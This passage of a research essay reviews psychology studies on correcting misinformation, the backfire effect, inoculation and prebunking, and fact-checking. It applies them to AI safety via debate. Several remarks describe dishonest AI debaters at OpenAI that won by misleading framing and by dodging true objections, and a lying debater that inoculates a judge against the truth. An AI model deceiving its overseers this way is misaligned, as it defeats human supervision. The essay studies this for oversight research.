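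Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares averaging correction and persistence effects to averaging a diet's success and failure. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has five pounds of success and five of failure, but averaging these to zero would wrongly imply that the diet had no effect. Similarly, if a false claim raises belief by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 20, the correction effect is +20 and the 20 points that remain are entered as a persistence effect of −20. The average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief.

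Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They quote its result as d = 0.11, from 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, while the original article reported d = 0.19, from 74 studies and 205 effect sizes. The figures differ because the article was corrected. Simmons explains in a footnote that Chan and Albarracín had found mistakes in how they coded some effect sizes. The preprint of the commentary still has the old figures, so Butler and colleagues evidently updated theirs before publication. The correction did not change the article's main conclusions or its pooling.

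Separating correction from persistence changes the result. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin give the correction effect alone as d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons used a statistical model that allows for several results coming from the same study and got 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence, which matches Chan and Albarracin's correction figure only by coincidence. Corrections of science misinformation therefore have a small to medium effect, and they leave nearly as much of the false belief as they remove.

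Chan and Albarracin defend the pooling on three grounds. First, they wanted to compare the effect of corrections with the misinformation that survives them, but only 28% of the experiments measured both, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence. Second, combining different measures is normal in meta-analysis. Third, selective publication seemed to have distorted the two sets of results in opposite directions. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from the correction results, and studies in which little misinformation persisted seemed to be missing from the persistence results, but the pooled results looked balanced.

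The third point matters because it implies that 0.39 is too high, but it is a weaker argument for pooling. Even if two biases roughly cancel on a graph, the average does not measure whether corrections work. It also depends on how many results of each kind researchers collected. Simmons points out that the pooled figure is positive largely because the dataset has more correction effects, and that equal numbers would have brought it even closer to zero. With his separate figures of 0.48 and 0.39, it would have been about 0.045, without any change in the corrections themselves. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original result from its data and code, but found that the effect became significant under other methods of meta-analysis.

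The two sides also disagree about whether anyone was misled, and Butler and colleagues have the better argument. They judged that 18 of 52 later papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections of science misinformation are ineffective. Chan and Albarracín accepted six of the 18 and rejected nine of the other 12 because, they said, those papers were referring to the debunking effect and not the correction effect. But one of the nine describes debunking as "not only ineffective on average" but often counterproductive, which is hard to read as a remark about a balance between two effects. Albarracín made the same mistake in a later chapter, *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025), which cites the 2023 paper for "the effect of the correction, which did not achieve statistical significance." In fact, the correction effect was significant, and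 only the pooled effect was not.

The two camps disagree less on the substance than their exchange suggests. In October 2025, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both signed *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. In it, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) write that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

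### Is a new belief 34 times easier to plant than to correct?

Albarracín and Zhou also claim that introducing a new belief is 34 times more effective than correcting an old one, which would be very bad news for debate if true. They use the 2017 meta-analysis to put the odds of misinformation succeeding at 272 to 1 and the odds of a correction succeeding at about 8 to 1.

The chapter doesn't show the calculation, but the figures appear to come from exp(πd/√3), a standard formula for converting an effect size into odds. The formula gives 267 for d = 3.08, the top of the range for misinformation, and 7.9 for d = 1.14, the bottom of the range for correction. These match the published figures, allowing for rounding, and this choice of endpoints makes the contrast as large as possible. Using the opposite ends is just as legitimate. The formula then gives 79 for misinformation (d = 2.41) and 11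 for correction (d = 1.33), so the ratio falls from 34 to about 7.

The persistence effects can help show which estimate is closer to the truth. If misinformation moved people by 3.08 and corrections moved them back by 1.14, the persistence effect should have been about 1.94. Chan, Jones and colleagues measured 0.75 to 1.06. With 2.41 and 1.33 instead, the expected effect is 1.08, just above that range. The check is rough because the averages come from different comparisons, but it favours a ratio of 7 or less.

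Even the figure of 7 is easy to misread, because the formula turns differences into multiples. Measured in standard deviations, the false claims moved people between 1.8 and 2.7 times as far as the corrections did. The odds figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of believing something in one group with the odds in another. They are not the chances that a message will succeed, and how much they change a verdict depends on how likely people were to believe the claim beforehand.

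Suppose 5% of judges would believe a false claim without hearing any argument for it. Multiplying their odds by 267 raises the share of believers to 93%, and dividing by 7.9 then lowers it to 64%, so most judges would still believe the claim after the correction. With 79 and 11 instead, the share rises to 81% and then falls to 27%, so most would reject it. The same meta-analysis supports both calculations. For science misinformation, the ratio of the claim's effect to the correction's is smaller still, at about 3.5. Albarracín and Zhou put the chances of the initial claim succeeding at 7 to 1, and by the same formula a correction effect of 0.39 corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1.

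Even a better calculation would not settle whether the comparison is fair. Albarracín and Zhou describe the false claims in these experiments as landing on a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. Participants read that there was paint in a closet or, in an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, read a report about whether a political candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. They knew nothing about the subject beforehand, and nobody contradicted the report when they first read it. They would have believed a true report just as readily under those conditions. The correction then had to displace an existing belief. The experiments therefore compare a first message, which happens to be false in every case, with a second one.

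Albarracín and Zhou's reasons for the difference have little to do with truth. People average new information with what they already think, doubt messages that conflict with what they know, and get annoyed when contradicted. All three tendencies would also protect a true belief from a false correction. Averaging alone would produce something like the results above. If people with no prior view hear a claim and then a denial, trust both speakers equally, and can't tell which is right, they can give the two equal weight and end up halfway between them. The correction would then remove about half of the false belief.

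A fairer test would give some participants a false claim followed by a true correction, and others a true claim followed by a false "correction". If truth has an advantage, the true correction would remove more of the original belief than the false one. If both removed half, the advantage would belong to whoever spoke first. Debate can reduce that advantage by having both sides state their answers before the argument starts, and by telling the judge to expect one side to lie. The first speaker's advantage matters most when the judge knows little about the subject, as will often be true of people supervising an AI system more expert than they are.

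Corrections may also seem more effective in the laboratory than they would be elsewhere because the claims being corrected are often invented. Another article quoted in Chan and Albarracin's reply, by Zhou and Shen (2024), cites Walter and Murphy for the finding that corrections of real-world misinformation may be 60% less effective than corrections of claims made up for an experiment. A student who has just read about a closet full of paint has no stake in the claim, and is easier to correct than a judge who has believed something for years and whose friends believe it too.

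## What makes a refutation work, and how long it lasts

Some corrections remove most of a false belief, and others do nothing. A critic can choose how specific to be, whether to offer another explanation, and how soon to object, but can't control other conditions, such as how often the judge has already heard the false claim and how much she trusts whoever made it.

### Naming the claim and replacing it

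An experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared four corrections with no correction. Two stated the false claim and two only alluded to it. One of each pair also gave another explanation for what had happened. The table shows how much each correction reduced the average number of times people relied on the claim.

| | With another explanation | Without one |
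|---|---|---|
| Correction names the claim | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Correction only alludes to the claim | 2.51 | −0.04 |

Either ingredient was enough to greatly reduce people's reliance on the false claim. People whose correction had neither relied on the claim as much as people who read no correction. A critic who says only that the opponent's case is misleading is offering much the same kind of correction. That fits the physics debates at OpenAI, in which judges did worse when the honest debater attacked the opponent's framework without building a case.

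Detail seems to help too. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*, Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis found that corrections did better when they explained at length why a claim was false. The proposed reason is that details help fill the gap a bare retraction leaves. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give because, as Simmons points out, such comparisons between studies are correlational, so the studies with detailed corrections may have differed in other ways.

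*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) tested three additions to a bare retraction, using 251 participants. Some read arguments against the false claim, some read a warning that opinions tend to persist after the evidence for them is discredited, and some wrote their own reasons why the opposite might be true. The arguments participants read had a very large effect, and the other two additions had medium effects.

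The same researchers then tested a real issue. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), 876 young adults in the UK read an invented blog article reporting that companies with remote workers are more productive. After the retraction, the article still influenced the opinions of 364 of them (42%). Some then read three sourced arguments that office work is more productive. Others read three sourced arguments for a weaker conclusion, that remote work is not more productive. The two versions worked about equally well, and combining arguments with a warning about the bias worked better than using the arguments or the warning alone. So a critic may not have to prove the opposite of a false claim if they give reasons why it is unsupported.

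However, Siebert and Siebert counted a treatment as successful if it brought opinions back towards their starting point. Arguments for office work would probably have moved people in that direction even if they had never read the article. The treatment may have offset the false report without removing its influence. Offsetting a report is enough for a single verdict, but a liar could offset a true report in the same way.

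The order of a correction's parts matters less than whether they are included. Fact-checkers have long disagreed about whether to open with the myth, open with the fact, or leave the myth out. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared these formats in four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and then a correction. The groups' average scores on a five-point scale of accurate beliefs were 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50, too close to tell apart. On one question, however, readers who saw the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, compared with 88% or 89% in the other groups. The correction had given the figure as 97%. The researchers were wary of this difference because it came from a single question.

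Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.29. The effect was weaker when the fact-check refuted only part of a claim. If a judge reasons like these participants, a critic who finds only one flaw in an argument may leave the judge believing the rest.

### Trust, repetition and delay

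Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if a credible source made the false claim, if people heard it several times before the correction, or if the correction came after a delay. Corrections work better if they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview, or come from the source of the false claim.

Debate keeps the delay before a correction short, because the critic answers in the next turn. This may help little over short intervals, since correcting the warehouse story earlier did not help its readers. Repetition is harder to prevent, because the liar also gets a next turn and can use it to restate the claim. A correction is most persuasive when it comes from the liar, who normally has no reason to make one. Cross-examination comes closest to producing such a correction when it draws a contradiction from the liar.

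Neither debater starts with a reputation, so neither the liar nor the critic benefits from prior credibility. Telling the judge to expect lies could further weaken the critic, because a judge who distrusts both debaters may discount the refutation along with the lie. One experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* gave people corrections of claims they had not met before. On rating scales, the corrections reduced reliance on the claims by d = 0.47 when readers had little reason for scepticism. When the researchers made readers sceptical, the reduction was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

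The critic's best answer is probably an argument that the judge can assess without trusting anyone. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis *How to Unring the Bell* found that corrections that appealed to coherence (how well the parts of an account fit together) did better than those that appealed to credibility.

Political loyalty is another obstacle. Albarracín told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that polarized misinformation is "more than twice as hard" to debunk as other misinformation. If that ratio comes from the pooled figures in the 2023 meta-analysis, it does not mean that corrections of polarized claims change people's beliefs half as much.

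Polarized beliefs can also change. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) randomly assigned 871 Republicans to read about either election integrity or general politics just before the 2024 US election. Reading about election integrity raised their confidence in past and coming elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect was still there two weeks later, after their candidate had won.

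### The backfire effect

For several years, many researchers feared that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. In a 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction believed this more strongly than conservatives who did not. If this "backfire effect" were common, a truthful critic would do better to stay silent when a judge was already committed to a false claim.

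The backfire effect is uncommon. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing topics on which backfire seemed likely, and reported in 2019 that no correction reliably produced it. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), list many other failures to find the effect. They also note that worldview backfire had appeared only in subgroups of participants, and not consistently in the same ones.

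Their own explanation is noisy measurement. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 2 points on a ten-point scale. If the difference between a person's answers before and after also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 2% of people will seem to believe the claim more strongly after the correction. With a standard deviation of 4 points, about 31% will. A researcher who looks through enough subgroups may find one where average belief rises.

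To test this, they ran two experiments in which 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims (for instance, that the yeast spread Marmite is mostly meat) and rated them again three weeks later. One group read corrections after the first rating, and a control group read none, to show how much answers change without correction. No claim backfired more in the correction group than in the control group. Questions that the control group answered less consistently seemed to show backfire more often in the correction group, with correlations of −.61 and −.73 between reliability and backfire. Backfire did not depend on how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it. This is good evidence that noise produced many of the reported cases, though it cannot rule out backfire among extreme believers, whom the researchers did not seek out.

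A second version of the worry is that a critic who repeats a lie to refute it might strengthen it, because people tend to believe statements they have heard before. The most cited evidence is an unpublished study from 2007, in which people who read a leaflet of vaccine "myths versus facts" had less favourable attitudes than people who never saw it. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried to reproduce a later vaccine study that had found a similar result, but could not.

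*Familiarity backfire effects* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of repetition and correction in five studies with 4,337 people. Participants read false stories about companies, with or without a fact-checking label. Repeating a story reliably increased belief in it, but a label usually cancelled the increase. Labels that called the story false lowered belief below its starting level, while labels that called it disputed had a weaker effect. Repetition did not raise belief by more than the correction lowered it in any of the studies, and the corrections also worked after a delay.

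Of 15 earlier papers that Nibat and colleagues list, six reported a familiarity backfire, two had mixed results and seven found none. But some of the papers that reported it had no group without a correction, so they showed that people misremembered myths as facts but could not show that the correction had made things worse. A critic can therefore quote a false claim to answer it, as long as they make it unmistakably clear that the claim is false.

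### How fast corrections fade

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) describes eight experiments that questioned the same people more than once during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The paper originally reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. Those figures are wrong, though people still cite them.

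*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, issued in 2026, gives estimates of 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The confidence interval for the later estimate runs from slightly below zero to 76%. These figures replace those from an earlier analysis, in which a coding error had made the two-week effect look statistically significant. Of the six issues that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still showed a clear effect. It concerned a remark by Donald Trump about the separation of children from their parents, and the correction had barely faded.

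Other corrections last longer. In the experiments with 21 false claims, the corrected group still believed the claims much less than the other group did after three weeks. The Republicans' confidence in elections lasted at least two weeks. Each correction in the experiments with 21 claims was about 60 words long and included an explanation and a named source, and participants had to say how surprising they found it. These features may have made the corrections easier to remember, but nobody has compared the studies closely enough to know.

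Repeating a correction may not make its effect last. Carey, Guess and colleagues tested fact-checks of COVID-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada, and reported in 2022 that the gains in accuracy did not persist even after repeated exposure. Telling people what is true may help more. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, in their work on correction formats, cite an earlier experiment in which people sustained a belief change over a week better after reading that something was true than after reading that something was false. This is another reason for a critic to argue for the right answer as well as against the wrong one.

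The fading of a refutation's effect hardly matters to a judge who rules within the hour. It matters more to someone who supervises a project over several weeks and relies on what they remember of earlier disputes.

### Beliefs the correction never mentions

People also draw conclusions from a false claim, and they may keep those conclusions after the claim is refuted. *Does truth matter to voters* describes an experiment in which a news report first stated that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of a robbery, and later that police no longer suspected them. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some participants answered that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language. The report had never mentioned one, and most participants could recall the correction.

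Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, measured belief in a false claim separately from the conclusions people draw from it. In their first study, 263 Americans read a news article about an invented fraud, and half then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it changed readers' conclusions about the accused person's character and likely behaviour. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults and several forms of correction, gave the same result. Part of the researchers' explanation is that "he did not commit this fraud" does not logically contradict "he is the sort of person who would", even when the fraud was the only reason for thinking so.

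*Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) criticizes the field for measuring too often whether people think a claim is accurate, and too seldom what they infer from it, how they feel and what they do. The brand studies support this criticism, because corrections largely removed belief in the false stories but only partly restored people's opinion of the companies.

But a correction can sometimes move attitudes as far as the falsehood did. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that in the 2020 election experiments, misinformation lowered ratings of the people and institutions concerned by 0.74 points and fact-checks raised them by 0.80. Both effects were tiny, and beliefs moved about 13 times as far as attitudes.

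Averages can mislead here as well. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, people read good or bad news about a hospital and then a correction. On average, the news had almost no remaining influence on their impression of the hospital (0.01). But corrected bad news still counted against the hospital (0.82), and corrected good news also counted against it, because the correction pushed opinion past neutral (−0.80). This seems to conflict with Chan and Albarracín's finding that pleasant misinformation is harder to correct. The difference may lie in whether researchers measure belief in a claim or the impression it leaves.

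These inferences should have less influence in a debate over a narrow factual question, because the judge rules on the claim itself. They could still mislead the judge if a liar accuses the critic of dishonesty. Even after the critic disproves the accusation, the judge may trust the critic less than the liar.

### Going around the claim

Calabrese, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín have studied an alternative called bypassing, which leaves the false claim alone and strengthens other beliefs that support the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone opposes a genetically modified crop after reading, falsely, that it causes allergies. Bypassing would mean telling them that the crop needs less insecticide, rather than correcting the claim about allergies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that the team's experiments showed bypassing can counter the effects of misinformation on support for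 policies.

Bypassing suits a campaigner, who cares about the policy and doesn't need to change the belief about allergies. It is of little use to a critic when the judge must decide whether the crop causes allergies. If the judge must decide whether the crop should be planted, both sides can bypass, and the method works equally well for a liar who wants to avoid a true objection. The dishonest debaters at OpenAI often avoided true objections.

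## Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim before they believe it, whereas a later correction has to displace a belief they already hold. In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues recommend prebunking as the "first line of defense" against misinformation. A debate judge could get such a warning from training before the debate, or from a truthful critic who rebuts the liar's argument before the liar makes it.

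### McGuire's inoculation experiments

The idea comes from William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois in the early 1960s. He thought that people who avoid arguments against their beliefs become like someone raised in a germ-free environment. They feel sure of a belief that nobody around them questions, but they have never practised defending it, so a strong attack does a lot of damage. His remedy, modelled on a vaccine, was to show people a weak version of an argument against their belief, along with a detailed rebuttal. The weak argument alerts people that someone could attack the belief, and the rebuttal gives them an answer.

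McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students. He used four health beliefs that students at the time took for granted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and have a chest X-ray every year. The students read messages of about 600 words, supposedly to help develop a test of analytic thinking. Attack messages developed two arguments against a belief. Defensive messages either rebutted two such arguments or gave two reasons for the belief without mentioning objections. The defence came either before or after the attack, which used either the arguments that the defence rebutted or different ones.

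On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 among students who had read nothing about the topic and 9.94 among those who had read only an attack. The table shows the averages for students who read both an attack and a defence.

| Defence | Rebutted arguments, defence first | Rebutted arguments, attack first | New arguments, defence first | New arguments, attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals only | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
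| Supporting reasons only | – | – | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Both | 11.51 | 12.19 | 11.25 | 11.66 |

Rebuttals given in advance prevented 89% of the damage from the arguments they covered but almost none from new ones. Supporting reasons prevented little damage by themselves, although students who read them and faced no attack had the strongest belief (13.48). Rebuttals and supporting reasons together prevented about half of the damage from new arguments. McGuire thought this was because people ignore reasons for something they consider obvious until a rebuttal shows them it can be disputed.

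In two earlier studies, rebuttals alone had protected people against new arguments. Those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, while this one fitted everything into a single session. McGuire suggested that people need time to find their own reasons for a belief after learning that it is vulnerable. If so, a warning given minutes before a debate would protect a judge less than one given several days earlier.

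The method can work even if the belief is false. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone. A liar who speaks first could use the same method to inoculate a judge against the truth.

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined later experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted an attack better than people who read no defence (by about 0.43 when converted to d) and better than people who read only supporting reasons (about 0.22). Banas and Rains had to leave out McGuire's own studies because they reported too few statistics.

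In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis. They had 679 Dutch students read about antibiotics and investment in education, then attacked the students' beliefs about both two to seven days later. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no defence, 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons and 1.40 among the inoculated students, who had read objections and their rebuttals. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss. For antibiotics alone, though, the difference between the inoculated and undefended students could have been due to chance. The inoculated students also started with slightly weaker beliefs, perhaps because they had just read objections, and ended only 0.6 points above the undefended group.

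### Games and videos that teach techniques

To use McGuire's method, you have to know which belief will be attacked, and someone training a debate judge usually doesn't. Much modern prebunking instead teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques, in the hope that this will help with any topic. In the browser game *Bad News*, for example, players run a fake news outlet and learn the techniques by using them. Fransen and colleagues point out that this approach teaches people to spot misleading messages, whereas McGuire's strengthened a particular belief. They add that someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

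In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made five short videos about manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. They tested the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, and in a field test on YouTube. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the videos improved YouTube viewers' recognition of the techniques, and Google has since extended the approach to millions of social media users. They also note that few other field studies exist and that none has measured behaviour such as sharing.

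*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) describes tests of three videos about the manipulation techniques of scapegoating, taking things out of context, and discrediting opponents. The 50-second versions made people better at telling manipulative content from other content. The 20-second versions also helped people recognise the techniques, but mostly did not make them better at telling the two kinds of content apart.

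Recognizing manipulative content is also different from recognizing false content. An honest debater may use emotional language or attack the character of an opponent who really is lying, and a liar may use none of the techniques in the videos. Some of the dishonest debaters at OpenAI won by making only true statements within a misleading framework, and a judge looking for scapegoating and insults would have found nothing wrong.

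### Better judgement or more suspicion

Most early studies of the games measured whether players rated false news as less reliable after playing. Players who had come to trust all news less would also give lower ratings. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to find out whether the games had made players better at telling true news from false.

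Participants in these studies had rated news items on a scale, and a researcher can set the cutoff for accepting an item at any point on it. For each possible cutoff, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared the share of true items that people accepted with the share of false ones. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. If a game improves discrimination, players accept more true items for any given share of false ones, and the whole curve shifts. If it only makes them suspicious, they accept fewer items of both kinds, which moves them along the same curve.

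When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games may even be counterproductive, since rejecting something true can do more harm than believing something false. For example, they say, refusing a COVID-19 vaccine is more dangerous than believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease.

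In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford cites independent support from Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and reported in 2024 that training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

Other analyses favour the games and videos. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised that of real information (d = 0.20). General suspicion would have lowered both. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) tested for general suspicion more directly by reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made people better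 at telling real information from misinformation, and neither made them more suspicious overall.

Stafford finds this persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments came from the research group's own work. If they share a flaw, such as false news items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them does not remove it. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint using a different collection of studies, reached the opposite conclusion. It pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and finds that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, but made them more inclined to call information false.

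Van der Linden and colleagues accept that prebunking may slightly lower trust in some ambiguous real news. They suggest that this scepticism may partly reflect test design, for instance when a test contains more false items than true ones. They also argue that doubting a mostly true headline can be healthy if it is sensational.

The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. People can tell true items from false ones by spotting the techniques they have just learned if only the false items use them. But the same training can only lower trust in both kinds of item if both use the techniques equally often. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's result for comparable items is therefore more relevant to debate, because a liar trained to win will learn to avoid any sign the judge has learned to look for.

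*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a large experiment that included an inoculation stressing accuracy. The inoculation made people slightly better at identifying false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), but it made no meaningful difference to how they judged false statements in favour of climate action, or true statements on either side. The experiment therefore found neither a general skill at spotting false statements nor a general suspicion that extended to true ones.

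### Before, during or after the claim

McGuire's experiment is an early comparison of warning with correction, and the timing of the defence made little difference. Students who read both kinds of defence averaged 11.40 when the defence came before the attack and 11.93 when it came after, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

In 2021 Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed people news headlines with a "true" or "false" tag just before, during or just after each one, and asked them to judge the headlines again a week later. Tags shown after the headlines did most to help people tell true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham contrast this with a study by Grady and colleagues from the same year, which favoured warnings in advance. The delay before testing may explain the difference. The early warnings in Grady's study worked well at first, but two weeks later people widely believed the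 false headlines again, whichever kind of warning they had seen.

For conspiracy theories, van der Linden and colleagues cite a systematic review in which prebunking had larger effects than debunking. This comparison was between studies, though, not within an experiment that varied only the timing.

On this evidence, a truthful critic loses little by responding after the liar has spoken, and can then address the argument the liar actually used. A critic who rebuts in advance has to guess what that argument will be, and the advance rebuttal in McGuire's experiment gave no protection when the guess was wrong.

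Protection fades too. Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation made misinformation seem less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more when people got brief reminders, known as boosters. Maertens's *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (2025) tested why protection fades in five longitudinal experiments. The protection people gained from texts and videos could last a month, while the protection they gained from games faded sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped to restore it. A judge who works on debates for months would therefore need regular boosters.

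In the preprint with 30 experiments, people's discrimination was better three to four weeks after the training, but they were also stricter about what they accepted. A refresher might therefore renew their suspicion as well as their skill.

### Training a debate judge

McGuire's results suggest that a critic should combine rebuttals with positive reasons for the right answer, since only the combination gave much immediate protection against arguments the students had not seen. The critic can do this during the debate. Training beforehand is harder to tailor, because its designer doesn't know the question or what the liar will argue. A lesson on techniques helps on a new topic only to the extent that the liar uses those techniques.

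The simplest warning is to tell the judge that one of the debaters will lie. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A debate judge who reacts this way would not necessarily make more mistakes. For example, she might accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones without a warning, and 63% and 23% with one. If each debater relies on a single claim and she assesses the two independently, then with or without the warning she accepts only the true claim in just under half of debates and only the false one in about one in twelve. The warning mostly replaces debates in which she believes both sides with debates in which she believes neither.

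The warning hurts the truthful side when that side has more to establish. An honest argument with three steps, each of which the judge must accept, would succeed 51% of the time before the warning (0.8³) and 25% afterwards (0.63³). General suspicion favours whichever side can win by leaving the judge unconvinced, such as a dishonest critic of a true answer.

Paying people to be accurate may work better than warning them. In the preprint's analysis, payment improved discrimination without making people stricter. Van der Linden and colleagues report that it also reduced political bias, mainly because people became more willing to accept true news that conflicted with their politics. They also cite evidence that feedback can counteract excessive scepticism, although the preprint found that feedback had no significant effect on discrimination or strictness. Payment and feedback both require someone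 who already knows the right answers, so developers could use them to train judges on solved questions but not on the questions they need debate for.

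## Public fact-checking and the cost of refutation

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now called Brandolini's law. The factor of ten is a figure of speech he came up with around the time he watched a political talk show. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’* reports that the scientist Philip Williamson cited the law in a *Nature* article that urged his colleagues to challenge falsehoods online anyway.

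### What fact-checkers' work costs

Checking times vary too much to give a single ratio between the time needed to refute a false claim and the time needed to invent one. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteers' times fell into two clusters because they could quickly dismiss some claims by common sense, such as one about a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, while others needed detailed investigation. Machine-written briefs shortened the volunteers' work. Professionals check more details than volunteers do, and *Specious Sites* (2023) puts the work at hours per story. Calculating a ratio would also require knowing how long each false claim took to invent, which is much harder to observe.

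Researchers have measured the delay and reach of fact-checks better than the effort they take. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours on Twitter (now X) around the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers addressed 63 of them, or 47%. The median first fact-check came out four days after the rumour, when 79% of the posts about it had already appeared. The 63 rumours accounted for 52% of all the posts, so only about a tenth of the posts (21% of 52%) came after a fact-check existed.

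Few people then saw the fact-checks. Posts that linked to one made up 1.2% of the conversation about the 63 rumours. Wack and colleagues also cite browsing records that Guess and colleagues collected around the 2016 US election. Of the 111 people who read an article containing misinformation, only three (under 3%) also read its fact-check. The exact percentage is uncertain with so few people, but the overlap was clearly tiny.

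Other measurements of delay range from hours to months. In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) found that the sharing of fact-checks on Twitter lagged that of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours. *Specious Sites* reports that stories on unreliable news websites spread for one to two months on average before a reputable site checked them.

How hard a falsehood is to check also seems to affect whether fact-checkers answer it. In 2022 they covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of 32 about voter suppression, and a rumour's popularity made little difference. Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers favour claims that are easy to falsify over first-person accounts, such as a voter's story of being turned away. Fact-checking capacity is also shrinking. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024.

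### Experiments with real fact-checks

Fact-checks work well on people who read them. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that the fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the misinformation had raised it by less than 0.07. Coppock and colleagues report that 40% of the effect remained when participants in three of the countries answered again two weeks later.

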